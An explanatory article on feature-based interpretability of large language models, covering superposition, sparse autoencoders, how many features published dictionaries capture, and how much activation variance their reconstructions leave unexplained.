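# The limits of feature-based interpretability: how much of a large language model do its known features explain?

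## What is a feature, and how is one found?

Feature-based interpretability is a set of methods that try to split a neural network's internal activity into features, which are properties such as "this text is in Korean" or "this passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers then name the features, watch for them, and turn individual features up or down to change the network's behaviour. Since 2023, much of this work has been on large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

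Developers design the process that trains a large language model, but they don't design its abilities by hand. Training produces billions of numbers with no documentation. Mechanistic interpretability, the wider field that includes feature-based work, tries to recover the mechanisms those numbers implement. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for success: people understand a network's decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a "feature", even though its most popular method is meant to find features.

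### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first turn each token into a list of numbers (the token's embedding) and then pass that list through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one point inside the model. An activation with 1,000 entries can also be seen as an arrow in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and interpretability research relies heavily on this geometric view.

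The usual picture of how the layers fit together comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Each layer takes in the current activation, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

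new activation = old activation + the layer's output

The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

The residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that add to it. Each neuron, a hidden unit in an MLP layer, computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

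### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

Neurons were the obvious place to start looking for features, because an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align meaningful properties with individual neurons. The residual stream has no natural axes of that kind. If it is rotated, and every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Asking what entry 512 of the residual stream means therefore makes much less sense than asking what a neuron responds to.

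Early studies of image models found neurons that each detect one recognizable thing, such as curves. Many other neurons had no such simple description. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. Knowing that this language-model neuron is active on a token tells you very little about what the model has detected there.

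*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes two other problems in its account of the move away from neurons. Representations appeared to change from one layer to the next, and recalling a single fact appeared to involve many neurons at once.

### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. It builds on the earlier linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature is a direction in activation space and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops the superposition hypothesis in networks small enough to understand completely.

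If a network has only two dimensions to hold three equally important and equally rare features, the best way to overlap them is to point their directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle. For example, the features "Korean", "citation" and "HTTP request" could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores an input by adding up the directions of the features present. To recover a feature, it takes the dot product of the stored activation and that feature's direction (multiplying them entry by entry and summing the products), then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

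| Features present | Stored activation | Dot products (Korean, citation, HTTP) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Korean and citation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the other two pick up some negative interference, but the ReLU removes it and the network recovers the feature perfectly. When two are present, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the network recovers none of them.

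Whether the triangle reduces error depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each is present on 5% of tokens, independently of the others and always at strength 1. A network that gives two features an axis each and drops the third has an average squared error of 0.05 per token, while the triangle's is about 0.004. If each feature is present on 50% of tokens instead, the triangle does worse, at 0.56 against 0.50. Superposition helps only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

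The first of the two dimensions has a value of 1 for Korean text and −0.5 for both citations and HTTP requests. Anyone who studied it alone would find that it responds to several unrelated things.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on synthetic data and watched such arrangements form, including opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Real models have far more dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension, so they have room for many features that interfere only slightly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes how overlap in the toy model depends on how many features the network represents. With m dimensions and n possible features, the network can keep the features it represents perpendicular as long as there are no more than m of them. Beyond m, some have to overlap, even while the network still represents fewer than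 all n.

The toy-model work had a safety motive, the hope that a complete list of a model's features would help rule out harmful mechanisms. The paper also warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Superposition is the standard explanation for polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though no features are in superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected superposition as the cause of the field's best-known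 polysemantic neurons. The main tool for finding features is nevertheless based on superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features outnumber dimensions but only a few are present at a time, finding them is a version of an old mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves it approximately, with little compute. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to language models in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) did so independently.

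An SAE is a second network, separate from the language model. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, record its activations at one place, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation x from a few active units:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc compares the activation x with one learned pattern per unit, the bias b_enc sets how strong a match has to be, and f, often a ReLU, sets matches that are too weak to zero. The result, z, is usually much longer than x, and almost all of its entries are zero. Each unit is called a latent, and the set of latents is the dictionary. The second line is the decoder. W_dec holds one direction for each latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus a constant offset b_dec.

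Training adjusts all these numbers to make a quantity called the loss small. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, it is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activations, where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a charge for every bit of latent activity, and λ sets how much sparsity is worth in units of accuracy. The length ‖dᵢ‖ is there to close a loophole: without it, training could make every zᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long, and so dodge the charge while rebuilding the same x̂.

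The triangle example shows why the sparsity penalty matters. Suppose one dictionary has three latents that point along the three feature directions, and another has four that point right, left, up and down. Both can reconstruct the citation activation (−0.5, 0.87) perfectly, so they can't be distinguished by accuracy alone. But the first dictionary needs only one latent at strength 1, for a penalty of 1, while the second needs two, at 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37, so on this input the penalty favors the original feature.

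The sparsity penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of its latents. Suppose a single latent with a direction of length 1 should have strength 1. If the SAE gives it strength z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2 instead of z = 1. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes several designs meant to fix this shrinkage. A TopK SAE, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the K most active latents on each token.

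Dictionaries grew quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations recorded from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, or fewer than one in 100,000.

### A latent is not yet a feature

Both Anthropic papers call the units of the SAE "features", and much of the literature followed them. This can be confusing, because the word then refers both to what the SAE learned and to what the language model uses. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for a concept that the model itself operates on and "latent" for a direction that the SAE has learned, which may or may not encode a feature. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) similarly defines a latent as an encoder-decoder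 pair that belongs to the SAE and not to the data.

The difference affects which latents an SAE learns, as the triangle shows. Suppose Korean text and citations very often appeared together. Their two directions sum to (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. An SAE with separate latents for the two features incurs a sparsity penalty of 2 when it reconstructs that activation exactly, while an SAE with one latent pointing along the sum incurs a penalty of 1. If the pair is common enough, the loss is lower with a "Korean citation" latent, even if the model always handles the two properties separately.

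The loss would not correct this, because it measures only how well the SAE rebuilds activations, not how later layers use them. Bricken and colleagues saw an advantage in training without a latent's downstream effects, because researchers can then use those effects as an independent check. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might extract information from the activations that the model cannot use, so they preferred an encoder about as simple as one of the model's own MLP layers.

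### Probes and steering

To build a probe, a researcher picks a property, such as "this text is in Korean", collects activations from texts with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. A linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the activation and w and b are learned, and classifies the text as Korean when the result is above zero. Probes need labelled examples and can find only what someone thought to look for, whereas an SAE needs no labels but leaves its latents for people to interpret later. Sharkey and colleagues also point out that probes detect correlations, not causes. An accurate probe shows that an activation contains information about Korean text, but not that the model uses it.

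To test for causes, researchers intervene. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. With an SAE there are two common ways to do it. The simpler one adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation:

x′ = x + α dᵢ

The other is clamping, which fixes the latent at a chosen value c whatever the text. One of the latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary, is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To clamp it, a researcher encodes the activation, overwrites that one entry of z with c, and decodes. The SAE's rebuild is imperfect, so simply swapping it in would also damage everything that the SAE missed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a standard remedy in its own experiments, which set latents to zero: compute the error e = x − x̂ first, hold it fixed, and add it back after the edit.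 Because the decoder is linear, the whole procedure then reduces to

x′ = x + (c − zᵢ) dᵢ

Clamping therefore adds an amount that depends on the text. It adds nothing where the latent was already at c and the full amount where the latent was inactive, which may be in a recipe or a tax question. Every later layer then works from the altered activation.

### Five questions under one name

People who say that researchers "understand the features" of a model may mean that the researchers have achieved any of several things, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving another.

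- How many of the model's features have a matching latent? A dictionary can contain millions of latents and still lack one for a concept that the model plainly knows.
- How much of the activity do the latents rebuild? Whatever ends up in the error e has no latent and no name.
- How do the features interact? A list of parts does not say which of them combine to produce an answer. Researchers call a set of parts and connections that produces some behaviour a circuit.
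- Are the names right? A person or a language model usually names a latent after looking at examples of text on which it is active, and a name that fits those examples can fail on others.
- Are the latents the model's own units? Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They left the question open, though similar features did turn up in different models, and they took that as a hint that features have some existence beyond any one network.

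## How many features does a large model have, and how many have been found?

Nobody knows how many features a large language model has. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggested that fully mapping a leading model might take billions or even trillions of features, but this was a guess, and OpenAI had not counted anywhere near that many. Researchers have counted narrower things: the latents in a dictionary, the latents that ever become active, and the concepts on a chosen list that have a matching latent.

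### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published the founding measurements in May 2024. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, so the experiment gives no count for any other depth. They chose the residual stream because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute, and they chose the middle of the model because they expected it to hold interesting abstract features.

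Many of the latents were dead, meaning that they were not active on any of the 10 million tokens the team sampled after training.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. In this kind of SAE, a training step on a token leaves the latents that are inactive on it essentially unchanged, so a latent that no longer activates on any token stays dead.

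Some of the 65% counted as dead may be working latents that respond only to rare concepts. If a latent responds only to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, it has about a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, so it would almost always count as dead. However, latents often respond weakly to related things as well, which would make them active more often than this example assumes.

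### Which London boroughs have a latent?

To find what a dictionary is missing, researchers need a list of concepts that the model can demonstrably use and a way to check whether the dictionary has a latent for each one. A count of live latents doesn't show these gaps.

For each concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short phrase that ended in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token. They took the five most active and had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responds to. A human rater judged the concept found if an explanation identified it, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent. An explanation that mentioned "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, while "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely pass.

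Claude 3 Sonnet can list all 32 London boroughs when asked, and it can name tens of streets in many of them. But in the 34-million-latent dictionary, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, leaving about a dozen that the model can list but for which they found no latent.

The test can err in both directions. It would miss a good latent for a borough if that latent ranked sixth or if Sonnet explained it badly. It also accepts latents for part of a concept, so one that responds to a single neighbourhood could count as finding the whole borough. The gaps depended on how often a concept appears in text, which scoring errors are unlikely to explain.

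Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or never did not. The team measured this for elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. It chose single-word names with few other common meanings and estimated each name's frequency by searching a stand-in for the SAE's training text for the name with a space on either side. This overcounts an element like lead, because the search also picks up the verb. In all four categories, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency below which a given dictionary tended to lack latents was roughly the same across categories.

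### What a once-in-a-billion concept would take

The cutoff follows a simple rule. A dictionary has about an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of live latents:

frequency for a 50% chance ≈ 1 / number of live latents

That works out to about one mention per million tokens for the smallest dictionary, one per 2.7 million for the middle one, and one per 12 million for the largest. The odds rise with a concept's frequency along an S-shaped curve. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries almost coincided.

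For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the rule calls for about a billion live latents, roughly 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the latents died again, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of latents, so this dictionary would also need 83 times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. On those assumptions, the run would take 83 × 83, or about 7,000, times as much compute as the 34-million-latent one.

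Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule may come from Zipf's law, a pattern in many kinds of data where the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary's latents go to the most common concepts first, ten times as many latents should reach concepts ten times as rare.

Zipf's law also makes it hard to give a single answer to what share of the features researchers have found, because a dictionary can have latents for most of what comes up on an ordinary page and still lack them for almost all of the model's concepts. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a billion concepts that follow the law exactly, and that a dictionary has one latent for each of the 12 million most common. The dictionary covers 1.2% of the concepts, but those concepts make up 79% of all mentions, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n is about 16.9 for the first 12 million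 concepts and 21.3 for the full billion.

A dictionary can still capture a concept that has no latent of its own, because several latents can identify it together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. But someone who searched the dictionary for a New York City latent would find none, and would have to know which combination to look for.

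The experiment also doesn't show what causes the dependence on frequency. The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's own training data, so concepts that were rare in one dataset were rare in the other. The SAEs may have had too few examples of some elements to learn features for them, in which case more text about chemistry would help. Or Sonnet itself may never have formed a clean feature for an element that rarely appeared in its training data, in which case no SAE could find one.

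Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer with the same methods would take much more computing power than training the model had. They had no estimate of the total and weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to frame the goal.

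### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

Within weeks, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described a 16-million-latent SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4, trained on residual stream activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, over 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its latents were dead by the same 10-million-token definition, which leaves about 15 million live ones. That is more than Anthropic had in a dictionary twice the size.

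The improvement came mostly from two changes. Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder weights to match its decoder direction. They also added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed, so that dead latents could become active again. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. Dead latents therefore look like an engineering problem with a decent solution.

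Diminishing returns are harder to get around. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error that remains when training has converged, given the dictionary size n and the number k of latents that the SAE may use on each token. For k = 32, their formula reduces to about

error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

on a scale where always predicting the average activation gives an error of 1. With 16 million latents, the predicted error is 0.30. With a billion it is 0.25, and with a trillion 0.22. Halving the part of the error that shrinks takes a dictionary about 70 times as large, and the 0.20 never goes away, however many latents the SAE has. These are extrapolations far past the sizes that anyone had trained, so the figures for a billion and a trillion latents are only indications. Allowing more latents per token lowers the floor a little.

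Gao and colleagues were initially unsure whether the error should have a floor at all. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or some unstructured noise, that an SAE can hardly compress. If so, a low error would not prove that the dictionary is complete, and some of the remaining error would not come from missing features.

Gao and colleagues' results on training text are somewhat more encouraging than the estimate from Anthropic's figures. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew as about n^0.65, where n is the number of latents in the dictionary. At that rate, an 83-fold larger dictionary would need only about 18 times as much text and take about 1,500 times as much compute to train, compared with 7,000 times under Templeton and colleagues' assumption. But Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each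 latent has fewer tokens to learn from if the text grows more slowly than the dictionary. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens appears only about 40 times in 40 billion tokens.

The dictionary size needed also depends on the size of the language model. Gao and colleagues compared a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With k held fixed, the larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

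Gao and colleagues also tried a coverage test that doesn't rely on written explanations, which can be badly worded. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as the sentiment or language of a text, they searched for the single latent that best predicted the answer. In GPT-2 small, an early open model, dictionaries with more latents generally did better. The test takes little compute, but it depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. A dictionary could pass all 61 tasks while missing millions of features that nobody thought to include.

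### What the newest public dictionaries cover

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are closed models, so outside researchers can't record their activations and work on open models instead. The newest suites of SAEs for open models cover many more layers than the SAEs for those two models, but with much smaller dictionaries.

Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 for its open Gemma 3 models in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each layer has SAEs at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The standard dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 latents. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries with about a million latents.

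In June 2026, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a similar suite for chat versions of the Qwen3 models. The team, from Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology, trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they had so far covered only the residual stream in the first nine layers. They promised to release the code and weights in the following months.

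| Work | Model | Places covered | Largest single dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | one layer, one site | 34 million (12 million live) |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | one layer, one site | 16 million (15 million live) |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | every layer, three sites | about 1 million |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | every layer, three sites | about 65,000 |

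The totals are much larger if the dictionaries for all layers are added together. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 28 layers, each with three dictionaries of 65,000 latents, for a total of about 5.5 million latents. The largest Gemma model has about 60 layers, each with three dictionaries of 262,000 latents, for a total of about 47 million, which is more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary.

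These sums count some features more than once, because the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next, and a latent for Korean text can appear in many layers. When McDougall and colleagues tried to start a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, their method picked latents from different layers that represented roughly the same concept, and they had to develop a procedure to skip the near-duplicates. Their list of open problems includes how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice.

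Neither suite updates the count for a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Developers may have trained larger dictionaries on newer models since 2024. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 SAE studies, still cites the Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 papers among its sources on scaling up dictionaries.

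### Why the total is unknown

Geometry puts almost no upper limit on the number of features, because superposition needs only nearly perpendicular directions. Suppose every pair of directions must be within about 6 degrees of perpendicular, so that the cosine of the angle between them is at most ε = 0.1 in absolute value. Two random directions in d dimensions fail this condition with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is below e^(dε²/4), the expected number of failing pairs is less than one, and some arrangement with none must exist. For d = 10,000, that allows about 70 billion directions. Raising ε to 0.2, or about 11.5 degrees, allows more than 10⁴³. There is no reason to expect a model to use all of this room, and interference between features that are active together would limit how much it could use. The calculation shows only that we can't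 tell from the width of the residual stream whether a model has millions of features or trillions.

Researchers also have no agreed rule for what counts as one feature. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven more specific ones. Researchers could count those eleven as new features or as finer divisions of one the smallest dictionary had already found. Other additions are more clearly new, such as a group of latents about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest one. A larger dictionary adds some latents of each kind, and the total number of latents doesn't show how many are new.

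Near-duplicates appear within a single dictionary as well. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model explain all 36,864 latents of an SAE for SmolLM2, a small open model. At least six of the explanations describe small symbols, such as bullets and arrows, that mark menus, lists or headings. Those latents may differ in ways the explanations miss, or they may be versions of one feature. Marcílio-Jr and Eler built a tool that groups latents with similar explanations, because people can examine only a small fraction of a large dictionary by hand.

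Some latents may not be real features. OpenAI reported that many of the 16 million latents for GPT-4 activated with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent. The researchers chose the number of latents before training, and they could represent considerably fewer real features.

In general, we can't determine how many features a model has by enlarging the dictionary until the error stops falling and then counting the latents. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents uses only one per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation. Its error and sparsity would both be as good as possible, so neither measure would show that it had found no structure.

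The choice of training text adds another uncertainty, since an SAE can't learn a concept that never appears in it. The text for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries included no images and none of the chat-formatted conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. Some latents still responded correctly to images, so a gap in the text doesn't always produce a gap in the dictionary. Although the models they studied are chat assistants, He and colleagues trained their SAEs on educational web pages, where a concept that comes up mainly in conversation could easily be too rare to get a latent.

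Experiments with artificial data show that an SAE can miss most features when its assumptions about how often they are active are wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test with 128 known features, in which one training method sets targets for how often its latents should be active. The method recovered all 128 features when those targets covered the true range of frequencies, but only about five (3.9%) when they did not. The number of latents allowed per input also affected recovery. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents, but only 23.4% with 50. The researchers could calculate these percentages because they had created the features themselves, whereas nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model.

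Researchers can make an SAE more likely to learn rare concepts by training it on extra text about a specialist subject, or by changing the loss to give rare cases more weight. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which this helped, which suggests that at least some of the missing concepts are in the model and that the SAE had too few chances to learn them. However, researchers need to know which subject to look for before they can choose the extra text.

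## How much of the model's activity do the latents fail to rebuild?

An SAE's reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, can look small or large depending on how researchers measure it. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on one common measure, but by another, replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions lowers its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

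### Three measures and a worked example

The simplest measure looks only at the activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than guessing the average activation every time. "Variance explained" is 1 − FVU.

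The other two measures are based on the model's predictions. Researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and record how much its loss rises. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.3 to about 10%.

"Loss recovered" compares this damage with the damage from deleting the activation, usually by setting it to zero:

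loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with deletion − original loss)

Effective compute is the amount of training compute that would produce a model as weak as the one with the SAE inserted. To estimate it, researchers need a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as training compute C grows. A typical one is

loss = irreducible loss + a × C^(−b)

The irreducible loss is what even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.

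Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.3 with the SAE and to 10.0 with the activation deleted. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/8.0, or about 96%. Suppose also that the irreducible loss is 1.7 and the scaling exponent b is 0.15. The SAE then doubles the reducible loss, from 0.3 to 0.6. Since 2^(−1/0.15) is about 0.01, the model with the SAE has the same loss as one trained with about a hundredth of the compute.

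Both results depend on assumptions that a reader of the headline number can't see:

| Assumptions | Loss recovered | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 96% | 1/100 |
| Baseline uses the average activation instead of zero, for a loss of 5.0 | 90% | 1/100 |
| Irreducible loss is 1.5 | 96% | 1/23 |
| b is 0.30 | 96% | 1/10 |

### The argument over which measure is fair

Gao and colleagues reported both GPT-4 figures, the 10% in the main text and the 98.2% in a footnote. They argued that deleting the residual stream damages the model so much that even a very poor reconstruction can score well by comparison.

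Leo Gao, the paper's lead author, had already made this point in a 2024 online discussion with researchers who had used the zero baseline for a new SAE design. Gao guessed that GPT-2, a far weaker model, would itself "recover" about 90% of GPT-4's loss. Neel Nanda, one of those researchers, agreed that the baseline was "pretty sketchy" and preferred to replace the activation with its average. One of Nanda's co-authors said they had used zero mostly for continuity with earlier work, and objected that calculating effective compute takes a lot of resources because it also requires the losses of smaller language models. Gao replied that smaller models take few resources compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them.

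Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, later argued that many people outside the field don't realize how much SAEs reduce a model's performance. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs leave a model with 1% to 10% of its effective compute, or less, and blamed the misunderstanding on the habit of reporting loss on a linear scale. The same rise in loss is much worse for a good model than for a bad one. In the example above, a model whose loss rises from 2.0 to 2.3 loses 99% of its effective compute, but under the same scaling law a model whose loss rises from 4.0 to 4.3 would lose only 56%.

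Gao largely agreed. Nanda accepted that the problem was real and easy to overlook, but said the right scaling curve is usually hard to find and the plain increase in loss is a more practical measure. Nanda also guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large drop in effective compute, and wanted to judge them by how much they help with real tasks.

Gao and Bushnaq have the stronger argument about loss recovered, because a score that GPT-2 might pass can't show that an SAE has captured most of GPT-4. The 10% figure is a comparison of training compute, not the share of GPT-4's knowledge that the latents capture. Loss falls slowly with compute, so with an exponent b of 0.15, a model trained on a tenth of the compute has only 41% more reducible loss. On the other hand, Bushnaq argued that if someone destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, the rest might still get most of the common predictions roughly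 right. Any measure based on average predictions could therefore understate the damage to a large model's internal structure.

The 10% figure also covers only one SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through the model requires SAEs at many layers, and their errors may compound.

### How one direction can hide the rest

FVU can also make an SAE look better than it is. In many models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values at a few token positions, often regardless of the text's content. These massive activations can make the stream vary far more along one direction than along all the others combined.

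Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this in ten models and found that one direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. If w is that direction's share, the reported figure splits into two parts:

FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU everywhere else)

An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction so well that the total error stays small even when it rebuilds the rest of the activation badly. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The reported error understated the unexplained share outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

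The SAEs were small, with four times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, and were trained on only 5 million tokens. Larger dictionaries would presumably leave less error. But the distortion also appears in released SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the reported figure. Other suites rescale activations before training, which considerably reduces the distortion.

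A high figure for variance explained therefore means little without a breakdown of how that variance is distributed. The figure for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries was lower. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives it as at least 65% for all three sizes, which leaves up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

### The dark matter study

Researchers call the reconstruction error "dark matter", a term borrowed from astronomy. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in its own right in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 329 public SAEs for three open models: Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, because early tokens are easier for SAEs to rebuild. That left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000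 to fit their predictions and the rest to test them.

The main question was whether a linear map, a single fixed matrix, could predict the error e from the original activation x. The answer separates two kinds of failure. If an SAE has learned nothing about some direction, its error always contains the part of x along that direction, which a matrix can compute exactly. If the SAE instead activates slightly wrong latents, or gives them slightly wrong strengths, in a way that changes erratically from token to token, no matrix can predict the resulting error.

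The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues summarize this as about half. They averaged the score over the entries of the activation, so it isn't exactly a share of the total error, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out. They also checked whether the matrix was only undoing shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to make reconstructions too small. If it were, the predicted error would point almost exactly along x, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was around 0.5.

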